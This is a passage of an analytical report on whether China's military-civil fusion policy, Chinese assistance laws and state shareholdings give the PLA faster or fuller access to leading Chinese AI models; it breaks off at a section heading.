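# China's military-civil fusion and the PLA's access to leading AI models

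## What military-civil fusion is and which gap it might shorten

Military-civil fusion (军民融合), also called civil-military fusion, is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that each serves the other. Its best-known aim is to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, draw on companies, universities and laboratories outside the traditional arms industry. Several of those companies now make some of the world's stronger AI models. Many people outside China assume that, under this policy, the PLA gets whatever these companies build, while American forces have to bargain with private labs.

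### From Deng to Xi

China copied its arms industry from the Soviet Union. State-owned companies held monopolies, took orders from above and had little reason to innovate, and each version of the policy has been an attempt to fix this. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a Georgetown University study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), traces the policy back to Deng Xiaoping's "civil-military integration" (军民结合) in 1978. Deng wanted arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, which would help the civilian economy and make the arms makers more efficient. His policy ran in roughly the opposite direction to the one that worries Washington today.

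Hu Jintao introduced the current term, "military-civil fusion", in 2007, but few people in the United States paid attention, according to *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024). Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy, apparently in March 2015, and in January 2017 he set up a central commission for it with himself as head. Every province also got its own commission. The commissions are party bodies that plan and coordinate, while the PLA's own buyers still award the contracts.

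Xi's version is more ambitious than Deng's. Its goal is a single "integrated national strategic system", within which McFaul and colleagues identify two practical aims. The first is to move technology from civilian companies to the military. The second is to open defence procurement to civilian bidders, so that the old state-owned suppliers face some competition. The procurement reforms have had mixed success. AI was included early on, with China's 2017 national AI plan calling for transfer between military and civilian research in both directions.

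Then the phrase began to disappear. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, finds no public use of it by Xi after 2019 and no mention in the outlines of the last two Five-Year Plans, issued in March 2021 and March 2026. The article argues that Beijing stopped using the term to conceal a policy it was still pursuing, because Washington had started to cite the term as grounds for restricting investment and visas. The evidence for this is fairly good. The party's charter still listed fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision, and some of the provincial commissions are still at work. A laboratory in Qingdao that civilian scientists share with the navy's submarine academy dropped the phrase from its name but kept working on undersea warfare.

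McFaul and colleagues are more cautious, calling the reasons for the decline unclear, but they too see no change in the goals. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes a July 2024 party resolution that again sought to spur fusion, without specifics or a timetable. The policy seems to be still in effect, though its official documents have become a poor guide to what it does.

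### The claim and its critics

American officials have made the strongest claims about military-civil fusion. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that all companies operating in China, including foreign ones, "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said much the same three months later, adding that they must do so "under penalty of law". A State Department page from the same period, *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, describes a systematic reorganisation of Chinese science, meant to make new inventions serve the economy and the military at the same time.

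Remler (2026) applies the idea to AI in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He concedes that "practical friction" slows adoption, but argues that a Chinese company would have no "legal basis or political space" to refuse the party. *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, a comment by the British think tank BISI on the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, argues that fusion "faces no equivalent corporate resistance" and so gives China an edge in deploying military AI quickly, even where its technology trails.

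The best-known sceptics of military-civil fusion take it seriously, and the dispute is mostly about how automatically technology passes from companies to the military. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai wrote CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) after fusion had gone from a niche subject to a justification for a broad range of American policies. In a companion article, CNAS (2021) called the concerns legitimate, since Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. CNAS objected to loose use of the idea, as when the Trump administration tried to ban TikTok partly for being an "active" participant in fusion but had little evidence of harm. Two years later, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) still told a congressional commission that fusion was a consequential part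 of Beijing's strategy.

McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contracts, but they say it is unclear whether the policy of military-civil fusion is responsible for the trends they found.

### Three lags that add up

"Faster" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Take the distance between the best AI model in the world and the model that a country's soldiers use on an ordinary working day. That distance, measured in time, is a sum:

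gap = national lag + access lag + fielding lag

The national lag is how long a country's best model trails the world's best. The access lag runs from a model's public release to the first permitted use by that country's armed forces, and it is negative if they get the model before release. The fielding lag runs from first permitted use to routine use by military units.

In an invented example, country A releases the best model in the world. Its army permits use after 6 months and needs another 12 to make that use routine, so its gap is 0 + 6 + 12 = 18 months. Country B's best lab needs 8 months to match the model. B's army permits use 4 months after that and also needs 12 months to make it routine, so its gap is 8 + 4 + 12 = 24 months. B's faster approval offsets 2 of the 8 months by which its lab trails, leaving its soldiers 6 months behind A's.

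Now suppose that B adopts a fusion policy that works, cutting the access lag from 4 months to 1 and the fielding lag from 12 to 6. B's gap is now 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 months, and its soldiers have the capability three months before A's do, although its labs are as far behind as before. This is the BISI argument in numbers. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the real lags look like this is an empirical question.

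In the example, even if B's army adopted every model on the day of release and used it everywhere the next morning, a gap of 8 months would remain. To shorten it further, the army would need models before release, or B's labs would have to catch up.

Military-civil fusion mainly affects the PLA's access to AI models and its ability to field them. China's national lag behind the United States depends on chips, money, researchers and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Fusion can also affect this lag, because state funds and military research can flow back to civilian labs and help them. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cites an average lag of seven months since 2023 from the research group Epoch AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's China committee, holds that even a six-month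 lag is no longer a safe assumption in cybersecurity.

An army does not get access to a model all at once. It may be allowed to use the model on an office network long before a classified one, and a model can be routine in a military hospital but absent from every command post. A comparison of two armies therefore has to look at the same kind of network and the same kind of task in both, so that it doesn't, for example, compare paperwork in one with war planning in the other.

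### Open-weight and closed models

The access lag depends heavily on how a developer releases its model. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets the public download the weights (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and outsiders have to send requests to the developer's servers or negotiate a special agreement.

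For most customers this is a matter of price and convenience, but for a military buyer it can determine whether the model is usable at all, because armed forces do their sensitive work on networks with no connection to the public internet. Requests from such a network cannot reach the developer's servers, so the developer or a contractor has to install the closed model on the network. That requires an agreement on terms, secure facilities and a good deal of engineering. In May 2026 Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said he could not simply switch on other suppliers' models because connecting to a classified system "is not just putting your software on a public cloud" (quoted in Political Bytes, 2026).

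With an open-weight model the steps are simpler:

1. Someone downloads the file on an ordinary connection.
2. Someone carries it across to the isolated network and loads it onto servers there.
3. The unit adapts it, if it wants to, with its own documents.

The developer does not have to agree to any of this and may never learn of it. The House Homeland Security Committee worries about the same property in civilian use, where people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, making its origin hard to trace. The unit still needs its own servers and people who can run them, and security approval still takes time. The model also stays as it was on the day of the download until somebody carries in a newer one.

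Chinese developers favour open release. Remler counts at least seven that put out capable models with open weights, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Anyone can download these models, and the American companies Airbnb and DoorDash have used Chinese open-weight models too, so the PLA's use of one is weaker evidence of fusion than is often assumed. In March 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, relayed a newspaper report that PLA hospitals were using DeepSeek's models to help draw up treatment plans. Its *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) presented this as a sign of "Beijing's success in implementing" fusion. If the newspaper report is right, it shows that some PLA units put a new model to work within weeks, but not that DeepSeek gave the PLA anything it withheld from others.

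The PLA may not always be able to download the best Chinese models for free. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Chinese labs start to keep their best models closed, the PLA will have to get them by asking, paying or compelling the labs, which will be a much harder test of military-civil fusion than a free download.

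### What "faster access" can mean

People who say that the PLA gets Chinese models faster may have any of these in mind:

- It gets a model before the public does. This takes a private channel to the developer, and it is the only way to make the access lag negative.
- It gets a model sooner after release than another army would. Quick approval and quick purchasing are enough, and with open weights the developer need not be involved.
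- It gets more of the model. That could mean the weights of a closed model, the developer's engineers on site, or a version trained specially on military data.

How soon an army gets a model and how much access it gets can vary independently. One army might download a model on the day of release and never speak to its developers, while another might wait half a year and then receive a custom version with a team of engineers to maintain it. The Pence and Pompeo version of the claim implies early and fuller access as well as quick access, since a company that must share its technology must also share what it has not published. Evidence that a PLA unit runs a public model supports only the narrower claim that the PLA is quick to use models available to everyone.

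### A ladder of evidence

Public evidence about military AI comes in grades, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating one grade as another. In rising order:

1. Legal power: a law or policy lets the state demand help from a company. It does not show that the state has ever made the demand.
2. Request: a military buyer publishes a notice of what it wants, often called a request for proposal. Perhaps nobody supplies it.
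3. Award: a notice names the supplier that won the contract. The supplier may deliver late, or badly, or not at all.
4. Delivery: the buyer has the product. It may sit on a server untouched.
5. Use: units work with it, first in trials and later as routine.

Coverage of a congressional report of November 2026 shows how easily a request to buy a model can be reported as use of it. The report cites a PLA notice of 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed practice environment for computer attack and defence. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) correctly described the notice as evidence of what the military wanted to buy, and added that the committees had identified no live operation in which the PLA used the model. Another account of the same report was headlined *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

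Before the PLA uses a product, it normally issues a request, awards a contract and takes delivery, and researchers may find traces of each step. But a unit with a spare server can download an open-weight model without any of these steps. Finding no contract with DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that the PLA doesn't use its models.

The PLA publishes some of its procurement requests and contract awards, but much less about what was delivered and how soldiers use it. McFaul and colleagues used only published award notices, which leave out classified contracts, and they think their count almost certainly understates what the PLA buys.

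## Chinese laws that oblige companies to assist the state

Legal power is the easiest grade of evidence to check, because China publishes its statutes. When Pompeo said "under penalty of law", he implied that some law both requires companies to share technology with the PLA and penalizes them for refusing. Several laws come close. They differ in who may ask, when and for what, and none clearly obliges a company to give a PLA unit a better AI model simply because the unit wants one.

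### The National Intelligence Law

Foreign critics usually start with the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Whether the PLA can use it depends on Article 5. Under that article, the state intelligence agencies are the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and the military intelligence agencies (National People's Congress, *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2017, English version).

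Article 3 of China's intelligence law puts military intelligence under the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a chapter on the website of Canada's intelligence service, stresses that this control is exclusive. The drafters removed language from an early draft that implied other bodies might share the authority.

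Within the PLA, only military intelligence has powers under China's intelligence law. A naval engineering unit or a procurement office cannot invoke them in its own name. But *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, points out that the law never lists the individual agencies, so it is hard for outsiders to tell exactly which parts of the PLA have these powers.

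These are the provisions that matter most to a company:

- Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets.
- Article 14 lets the agencies require "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation.
- Article 16 lets their staff, with the right papers, enter restricted places, question people, and inspect or take relevant files, materials and articles.
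- Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings. They must return these afterwards, pay the fees due and compensate for losses.
- Article 28 punishes obstruction with workplace discipline, a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and with prosecution if the act is a crime.

The law also sets limits on intelligence work. Article 8 requires the work to follow the law and protect the legitimate interests of organisations. Article 19 forbids staff to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 31 allows them to be punished if they do. Under Article 27, anyone may report an abuse, and the authority that receives the report must investigate it. But these safeguards rely on the state to police itself, and no article lets a company suspend a demand while somebody else decides whether it is lawful.

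The legislature amended the law in April 2018. The version now in force still has 32 articles and lets the agencies require support, according to the legal website China Justice Observer.

### Security, defence and data laws

The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and organisations to give needed help to the police, the state security services and "relevant military organs", according to China Justice Observer. The military organs aren't limited to intelligence bodies, but the clause doesn't specify which ones are relevant or how they should request help.

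The National Defence Law, which the legislature last revised in December 2020, is broader still. It makes defending the motherland a sacred duty of every citizen and expects organisations to assist the armed forces' training and operations. A PLA officer could cite it to almost any company, but it would be a weak basis for demanding a specific file because it reads more like a statement of civic duty than a procedure for obtaining particular property.

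The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which would cover a model's weights. It obliges organisations to cooperate when the police or state security organs need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Those bodies must first go through a strict approval process, and the provision does not name the PLA among them.

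The Cybersecurity Law has the same gap. It requires network operators to cooperate with police and state security officials, and gives officials access to companies' proprietary code, according to *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). A 2025 amendment added a new Article 20, which commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*. The article does not require AI developers to hand over their models to anyone.

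### The mobilisation law of 2026

The most recent change, and the one most directly concerned with the military, is the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law. The legislature adopted this first major revision in sixteen years on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. The Chinese text is in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), published by 党建网, a website of the party's propaganda department. Article 2 defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength in response to a threat.

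The bill gained some relevant language in the legislature. NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026) reproduces the April draft, which in a single line called for a data service system for mobilisation. The final Article 7 adds that the state shall collect and use data closely related to mobilisation. Article 8, on advanced technology and mobilisation forces in "emerging fields", is also new. Article 4 now includes strengthening the "integrated national strategic system", the declared goal of military-civil fusion. A Taiwanese summary, 蕃新聞's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), counts AI among the emerging fields, which is a reasonable guess, but Article 8 doesn't mention AI.

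For companies the law works differently before and after a decision to mobilise. In peacetime they must complete "preparation work" (Article 10), and several articles give this some content:

- Under Article 26, companies that fall within a survey of the country's mobilisation potential must supply full and truthful information.
- Articles 27 to 29 cover an official catalogue of products closely related to defence. Military bodies state their requirements for these products, and the products have to meet them.
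- Article 47 tells organisations that carry military research or production tasks to stockpile what they need, including technology, data and software.

China's revised National Defence Mobilisation Law places a new duty on survey respondents, which Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defence University, singled out in an interview with 佟 (2026), *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*. An AI lab could have to report how many chips it has and what its models can do. This would help the PLA know what to ask for, but would not give it a copy of the models.

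The state can use the stronger powers only in response to a threat. Under Article 13, the legislature's standing committee decides on general or partial mobilisation when sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened, and the president then issues the order. The 2010 version did not include development interests. 蕃新聞 reads the addition as covering the economy and technology supply chains, so on its reading a foreign embargo on chips might qualify. Under Article 14, if a threat is direct and demands an immediate response, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures at once, while reporting to the standing committee.

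Once mobilisation begins, companies that supply technology, data or software for military research and production must put those needs first (Article 49). The government may also take civilian resources. The older power of requisition is closer to a forced loan, and the revised law adds expropriation, which transfers ownership to the state.

A district mobilisation office in Nanjing explained these rules to local businesses in November 2026. According to 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026), the government may take resources such as vehicles, sites and equipment only after mobilisation has begun and only if reserves fall short. It must register what it takes, issue a receipt, return the items promptly after use and pay fair compensation for direct economic losses. Homes and household necessities are exempt.

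These rules make sense for a truck, but it is much less clear how they would work for model weights, since returning a file does little for the owner if the borrower has kept a copy. A lab's main loss would probably be commercial, for instance if the weights leaked to a rival, and that may not count as a direct economic loss. Data centres are a more natural target, because servers are physical equipment and an army short of computing power would want them.

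### Could a PLA unit demand unreleased weights?

Suppose a Chinese lab finishes training a model in March and plans to publish the weights in June. In April, a PLA unit that runs cyber exercises asks for the weights. If the lab agreed and the unit began using the model that month, the access lag would be minus two months. Now suppose the lab refuses, there is no mobilisation, and the unit's lawyer looks for a statute that would compel the lab to hand over the weights.

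| Law | Who could ask | Available in peacetime? | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Military intelligence agencies | Yes | Probably, if they are "necessary" for intelligence work |
| National Security Law | "Relevant military organs" | Yes | Perhaps, but the clause sets no procedure |
| National Defence Law | The armed forces generally | Yes | Doubtful, as the duty is so general |
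| Data Security and Cybersecurity Laws | Police and state security | Yes | Perhaps, but not on the PLA's own demand |
| Mobilisation law: survey | Statistical and mobilisation authorities | Yes | No, only information about them |
| Mobilisation law: priority supply and requisition | Government and military authorities | No | Perhaps |

The unit's best chance of obtaining the model is through the National Intelligence Law, but a military intelligence agency would have to make the request and present the model as support for intelligence work. That case would not be hard to make, because Article 22 directs the agencies to use science and technology to screen and analyse intelligence, and language models are good at sifting large amounts of text. The agency could then require assistance under Article 14, or send staff to collect "relevant files" under Article 16.

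The lab could still dispute whether handing over the weights is "necessary". It might offer to keep the weights and run the model for the agency on its own servers. The agency would reply that it needs the weights because its secret material sits on networks with no outside connection. The law doesn't specify who would settle the dispute. It is also unclear whether the agency could pass the weights on to the unit that originally wanted them, since Article 19 bans disclosing trade secrets.

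The penalty for refusing is also uncertain. Article 28 punishes those who "obstruct" intelligence work, and Tanner points out that the law does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help. A manager who simply refuses might be acting lawfully, or might face fifteen days in detention.

Based on their text alone, these laws give military intelligence an arguable claim to unreleased weights in peacetime. An ordinary PLA unit can rely at most on a vague clause in the National Security Law and an even vaguer one in the National Defence Law. Pence's claim about all companies in China goes well beyond the text of these laws. No provision described here requires a lab to hand over a model without being asked.

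### Three views of how far the laws reach

Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, gave an early and influential version of the broad reading in July 2017. Earlier Chinese security laws mostly required people to protect secrets and report spies. He argued that the intelligence law moved from "defense" to "offense" by making companies help the state gather intelligence. The law doesn't define "intelligence" or give anyone an explicit right to refuse. It also ties intelligence work to Xi's "overall" concept of national security, which covers economics, technology and nearly everything else. American agencies have taken a similar view. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned businesses that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist intelligence efforts (NCSC 2023).

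Tanner's reading is strong on the law's lack of safeguards, which he contrasts with American practice, where companies have gone to court over demands for intelligence information. It gives weaker support to the claim about military-civil fusion because he was writing about intelligence work, and a duty to assist intelligence agencies does not automatically require companies to equip the military. He described the duties as owed to police and state security officials, although Article 5 also covers military intelligence.

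A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who must assist, but the final text lists only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner saw the change as a concession, though one of uncertain practical value, while Carlsson sees it as a deliberate choice to cover every kind of organisation. Carlsson's reading seems more natural, since a company is an organisation in ordinary usage.

Jeremy Daum, founder of the translation project China Law Translate, is the best-known advocate of a narrower reading, which has reasonable support in the text. Articles 7 and 14 both tie the duty to intelligence work done according to law, and Article 14 adds that the help must be necessary. Article 11 describes the agencies' task as collecting information on harmful acts by foreign organisations, or by people working with them or for them. If intelligence work means only this, "support" seems to mean help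 such as answering questions and providing access, and a demand for a company's most valuable product would be hard to justify.

But Article 2 describes the purpose of intelligence work much more broadly than Article 11 does, and Article 22 mentions technology. "According to law" is also a weak protection when the detailed rules may be secret, a possibility Tanner raised in 2017. The narrow reading shows that the text does not grant unlimited power, but not that anyone would enforce its limits if a company invoked them.

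Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, thinks the argument over wording largely misses the point. He was not convinced by a legal opinion that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had commissioned from the law firm Zhong Lun. The opinion ran to 37 pages, the Financial Times reported, and Huawei filed it with the American telecoms regulator to show that Beijing could not compel it to plant spyware in its equipment. In remarks from 2019, which the post *Huawei* reproduces, Clarke argued that the government has many ways to pressure a company besides prosecution, and that China "does not recognize any limits to government power".

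Others have reached a similar conclusion. *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says that the party uses law "to wield power, not constrain it". Carlsson writes that companies find it hard to resist state demands because of basic power relations and custom, and that the intelligence law mostly confirmed existing practice.

This is probably right about what a Chinese lab could refuse if the leadership insisted. A founder could lose licences, bank loans and the freedom to travel without a court being involved, and the state may also be a shareholder. The Huawei dispute also concerned a company's conduct abroad, where Beijing could at least say that it asks its companies to obey local law, whereas a lab in Hangzhou has no foreign law to cite as a reason to refuse.

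Clarke's argument, however, is about what the state can make companies do, not how often it does so or for whom. The government consists of many offices with different aims. One ministry may want a lab to sell abroad, which would be harder if foreign customers knew that the PLA took the lab's models before release. A PLA unit running a modest exercise may not be able to get the leadership's attention.

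This suggests the statutes are useful even if Clarke is right. Xu explained the 2026 revision partly as a way to set out in law which duties belong to the military and which to civilian authorities after years of reorganisation. Such laws establish which officials are responsible for asking companies for help. They may restrain a colonel who wants a lab's model weights, even if they would not restrain the Central Military Commission.

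There is a similar dispute over the mobilisation law. Yang Tai-yuan, who heads a security association in Taiwan, called it "essentially" a "blank check" to take over state, private and foreign companies, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. That may be close to accurate once a mobilisation order has been issued, but until then the government lacks the requisition powers that worry him most.

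### Evidence of use

This debate is based mostly on the wording of the laws and on inference. Tanner wrote within a month of the intelligence law's passage and had no cases to draw on. Carlsson, writing eight years later, cites detentions of foreign professionals under the Counter-espionage Law, but gives no example of an agency using the intelligence law to take a company's technology, and none involving an AI model.

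A real case might well stay hidden, because Article 7 requires those who assist to keep the work secret, and under Article 29 anyone who leaks secrets of intelligence work can be detained for up to fifteen days or prosecuted. A lab that had handed over its weights under this law could hardly announce it, and one that had persuaded officials not to take them would probably keep quiet too.

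## State ownership stakes in Chinese AI companies

The Chinese state owns parts of several AI labs, mostly through funds, but the founders of most of them remain in control. If it could outvote the founders of the leading labs, the gaps in the laws on assisting the state would matter much less, because a shareholder doesn't need a statute to ask a company for something.

Ownership is hard to measure because many labs developed with a Chinese operating company beneath a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, and Chinese records cover only the Chinese company. *Built and Owned* (2026), by the business-data firm WireScreen, traces each shareholder in five labs to its final owners as of 6 August 2026. If a city put up half the money in a fund that owns 10% of a lab, this "look-through" method credits the city with 5%, though the fund's manager would normally cast all of the fund's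 votes.

| Lab | Founders' position | Share traced to government bodies | Other notable holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by a group acting together | 4.9% | Tsinghua University, 3.5% |
| DeepSeek | 81.6%, before its second funding round | 0.28%, before the second round | Tencent, CATL, China Mobile |
| Moonshot AI | 51.8% | 18.1% | Tencent, Alibaba |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares, but 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure given | Alibaba, 12.6% |

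The fifth lab, StepFun, raised money from Shanghai state investment vehicles and the insurer China Life in January 2026, but WireScreen has no percentages for their stakes yet. WireScreen also leaves out Alibaba's shareholders because it covers the independent challengers. Alibaba trades in New York and Hong Kong, and a partnership of its senior managers has the right to nominate most of the board.

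### Zhipu's city investors

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and therefore had to publish its shareholders. In its draft prospectus, Knowledge Atlas Technology reported eight funding rounds that raised more than 8.36 billion yuan. The final prospectus makes it possible to sort the larger state-linked funds by the level of government behind them:

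| Fund | Government behind it | Share at listing |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | Central: the national pension fund | 1.52% |
| Dachen Chuanghong | Province: Hunan controls the manager, but others supply most of the money | 1.87% |
| AI Fund | City: Beijing | 1.81% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | City: Zhuhai | 1.88% |
| Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | City: Hangzhou | 1.31% |
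| High-tech Orinno | City zone: Chengdu | 1.13% |
| Zhongguancun Science City | District: Haidian, Beijing | 1.88% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | District: Daxing, Beijing | 1.13% |
| Zhihui Linghang | District: Pudong, Shanghai, with a private manager | 1.88% |
| Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | District: Wuqing, Tianjin, with two-thirds of the money and a private manager | 3.57% |

Together these funds held about 18% of Zhipu. Counting only the state's share of each fund lowers the total to about 15%, still three times WireScreen's 4.9%. The most likely reason for the gap is that WireScreen defines government bodies more narrowly and counts state enterprises separately. On either count, most of the money is local and very little comes from the central government.

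All of these stakes have shrunk a little since. In July 2026 Zhipu arranged to sell new stock equal to 4.25% of the company after the sale, according to Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology plans placement of 19,780,000 new H shares* (2026).

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which supplied $420 million at the start, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP in 2025. Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* that Liang put in more of his own money in April 2026, raising the registered capital by half. That increased his direct holding from 1% to 34%, which DigiTimes called a "veto stake" in *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*. China's company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major changes such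 as a merger or a new charter, so anyone with more than a third can block them.

In May the state seemed about to take a leading role in DeepSeek's first funding round. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead investor was the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, which is the state's main vehicle for chip investment. The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* suggested that DeepSeek was becoming a "state-backed national champion".

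In the deal that closed, Liang himself was the largest backer, contributing about 20 billion of some 50 billion yuan, according to Jiang and Chen in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. A Chinese account that Sinocism (2026) translated lists 10 billion yuan from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, and 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a central state fund, put in 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the round.

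A stock-exchange filing supports the reported size of that stake. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion*, reported that another fund had paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. At that price, 1 billion yuan would buy about 0.28%, which matches WireScreen's figure.

The terms are less certain. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relayed a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. According to that report, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, as The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises over USD 7 bln in debut funding round* also reported.

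A much larger second round followed in the autumn. *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (Zhang, 2026) reported it in October, and new registry records appeared in November. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership, and the company is now worth about 615 billion yuan. Tencent and CATL-backed funds each supplied about 9.6% of the round. China Mobile, a central state enterprise, and an entity under the state-controlled broker CITIC Securities each supplied about 7.7%. China Telecom also invested, but Yicai Global doesn't give the amount.

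China Mobile and the CITIC entity each hold an indirect stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek (7.7% × 17.3%). State-linked investors therefore hold at least 2.9% of the company, around ten times their August share. Liang's interest would have fallen to roughly two-thirds if he bought nothing in this round. It is not publicly known whether the new investors can vote.

### Moonshot and MiniMax

None of the thirteen direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body. WireScreen found eighteen government bodies that hold a combined 18.1% indirectly, through funds and partnerships. The central government holds 8.7% through the national pension fund (7.4%) and the commission that oversees central state enterprises (1.3%). The largest local stakes belong to the cities of Shenzhen (2.7%), Yangzhou (1%) and Shanghai (0.8%). Thirteen provincial, city and district offices with smaller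 stakes hold the remaining 4.9%.

The largest of these holders is a pension fund that invests to earn returns for future retirees. It invests through managers and is several layers removed from the lab, so it would be an odd way to obtain model weights.

At MiniMax the founder, Yan Junjie, keeps control through shares with extra votes. The largest outside owner is Alibaba, a competitor.

### What a stake allows its holder to do

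Most of the rights that come with shares concern money, and only a few bear on a lab's models:

- An economic interest entitles the holder to a share of profits or sale proceeds. It gives no access to models.
- Information rights let the holder see accounts and sometimes business plans. DeepSeek's non-voting investors reportedly get financial information and priority in later rounds, according to GMT8 Press. A fund might learn that a strong model is coming, but accounts don't contain weights.
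- Votes count in proportion to the stake. A holder of 0.28% who is the only outside voter still loses every vote to a founder with over 80%.
- A board seat brings earlier and better information, and a voice in decisions about customers and releases. One director cannot order engineers to copy a file, and owes a duty of loyalty to the company.
- A contractual veto lets an investor block listed decisions, such as a sale of the company. It could perhaps stop a lab from moving abroad, but the power to forbid a sale doesn't include the power to order a delivery.

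Suppose a city fund has a seat on a lab's board and wants to help a PLA unit get an unreleased model. The director it appointed hears in a board meeting that training has finished and tells the fund, probably in breach of confidence. The fund tells the unit, which now knows what to ask for. But the company still owns the weights, and its managers must agree to hand them over. A majority shareholder could replace managers who refused, but no state shareholder is close to a majority at Zhipu, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

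Some of these rights also expire. Zhipu's early investors had the usual special rights, including rights to information and to nominate directors. Under a June 2025 agreement, those rights ended when the company listed. Zhuhai's fund is now an ordinary shareholder with a stake of under 2%.

With a "golden share", the state takes a very small stake, typically 1%, in an important subsidiary and gets powers far beyond the stake's size, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that an arm of China's internet regulator had taken 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. The known cases mostly concern control over news, video and other online content, and the holders answer to propaganda and internet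 officials, whose work is far removed from PLA procurement.

A golden share could still help transfer a model if its terms covered technology, or if the state's director had a say in which customers the company serves. The national AI fund's position in DeepSeek somewhat resembles a golden share, since the fund has a tiny stake and an unusual right to vote. But an ordinary vote on 0.28% gives it almost no influence, and no published term gives it a veto or a board seat. A side agreement, if one exists, would matter far more than the size of the stake.

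### Subsidies and computing

In an annex to their joint report of November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's China committee describe three kinds of support for Chinese developers: state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees' main complaint is commercial. They argue that Chinese labs can run heavy losses and still offer prices that American developers struggle to match, so American companies come to depend on the Chinese labs.

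Even if that argument is right, we can learn little from it about the PLA's access. Cheap computing shortens China's lag in AI, but this helps the PLA only in the way it helps anyone else who downloads the models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) also describes "sustained state support" for Chinese AI, but as part of a strategy of spreading open models across the whole economy.

Subsidised computing could give the state a route to a lab's unreleased weights that owning shares does not, because a lab that trains on a state-owned company's servers puts those weights on machines the company runs. Encryption and contracts offer some protection, but the data centre's operator has physical access to the machines. There is no public case of weights leaving a Chinese lab this way.

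### Does state money go with military work?

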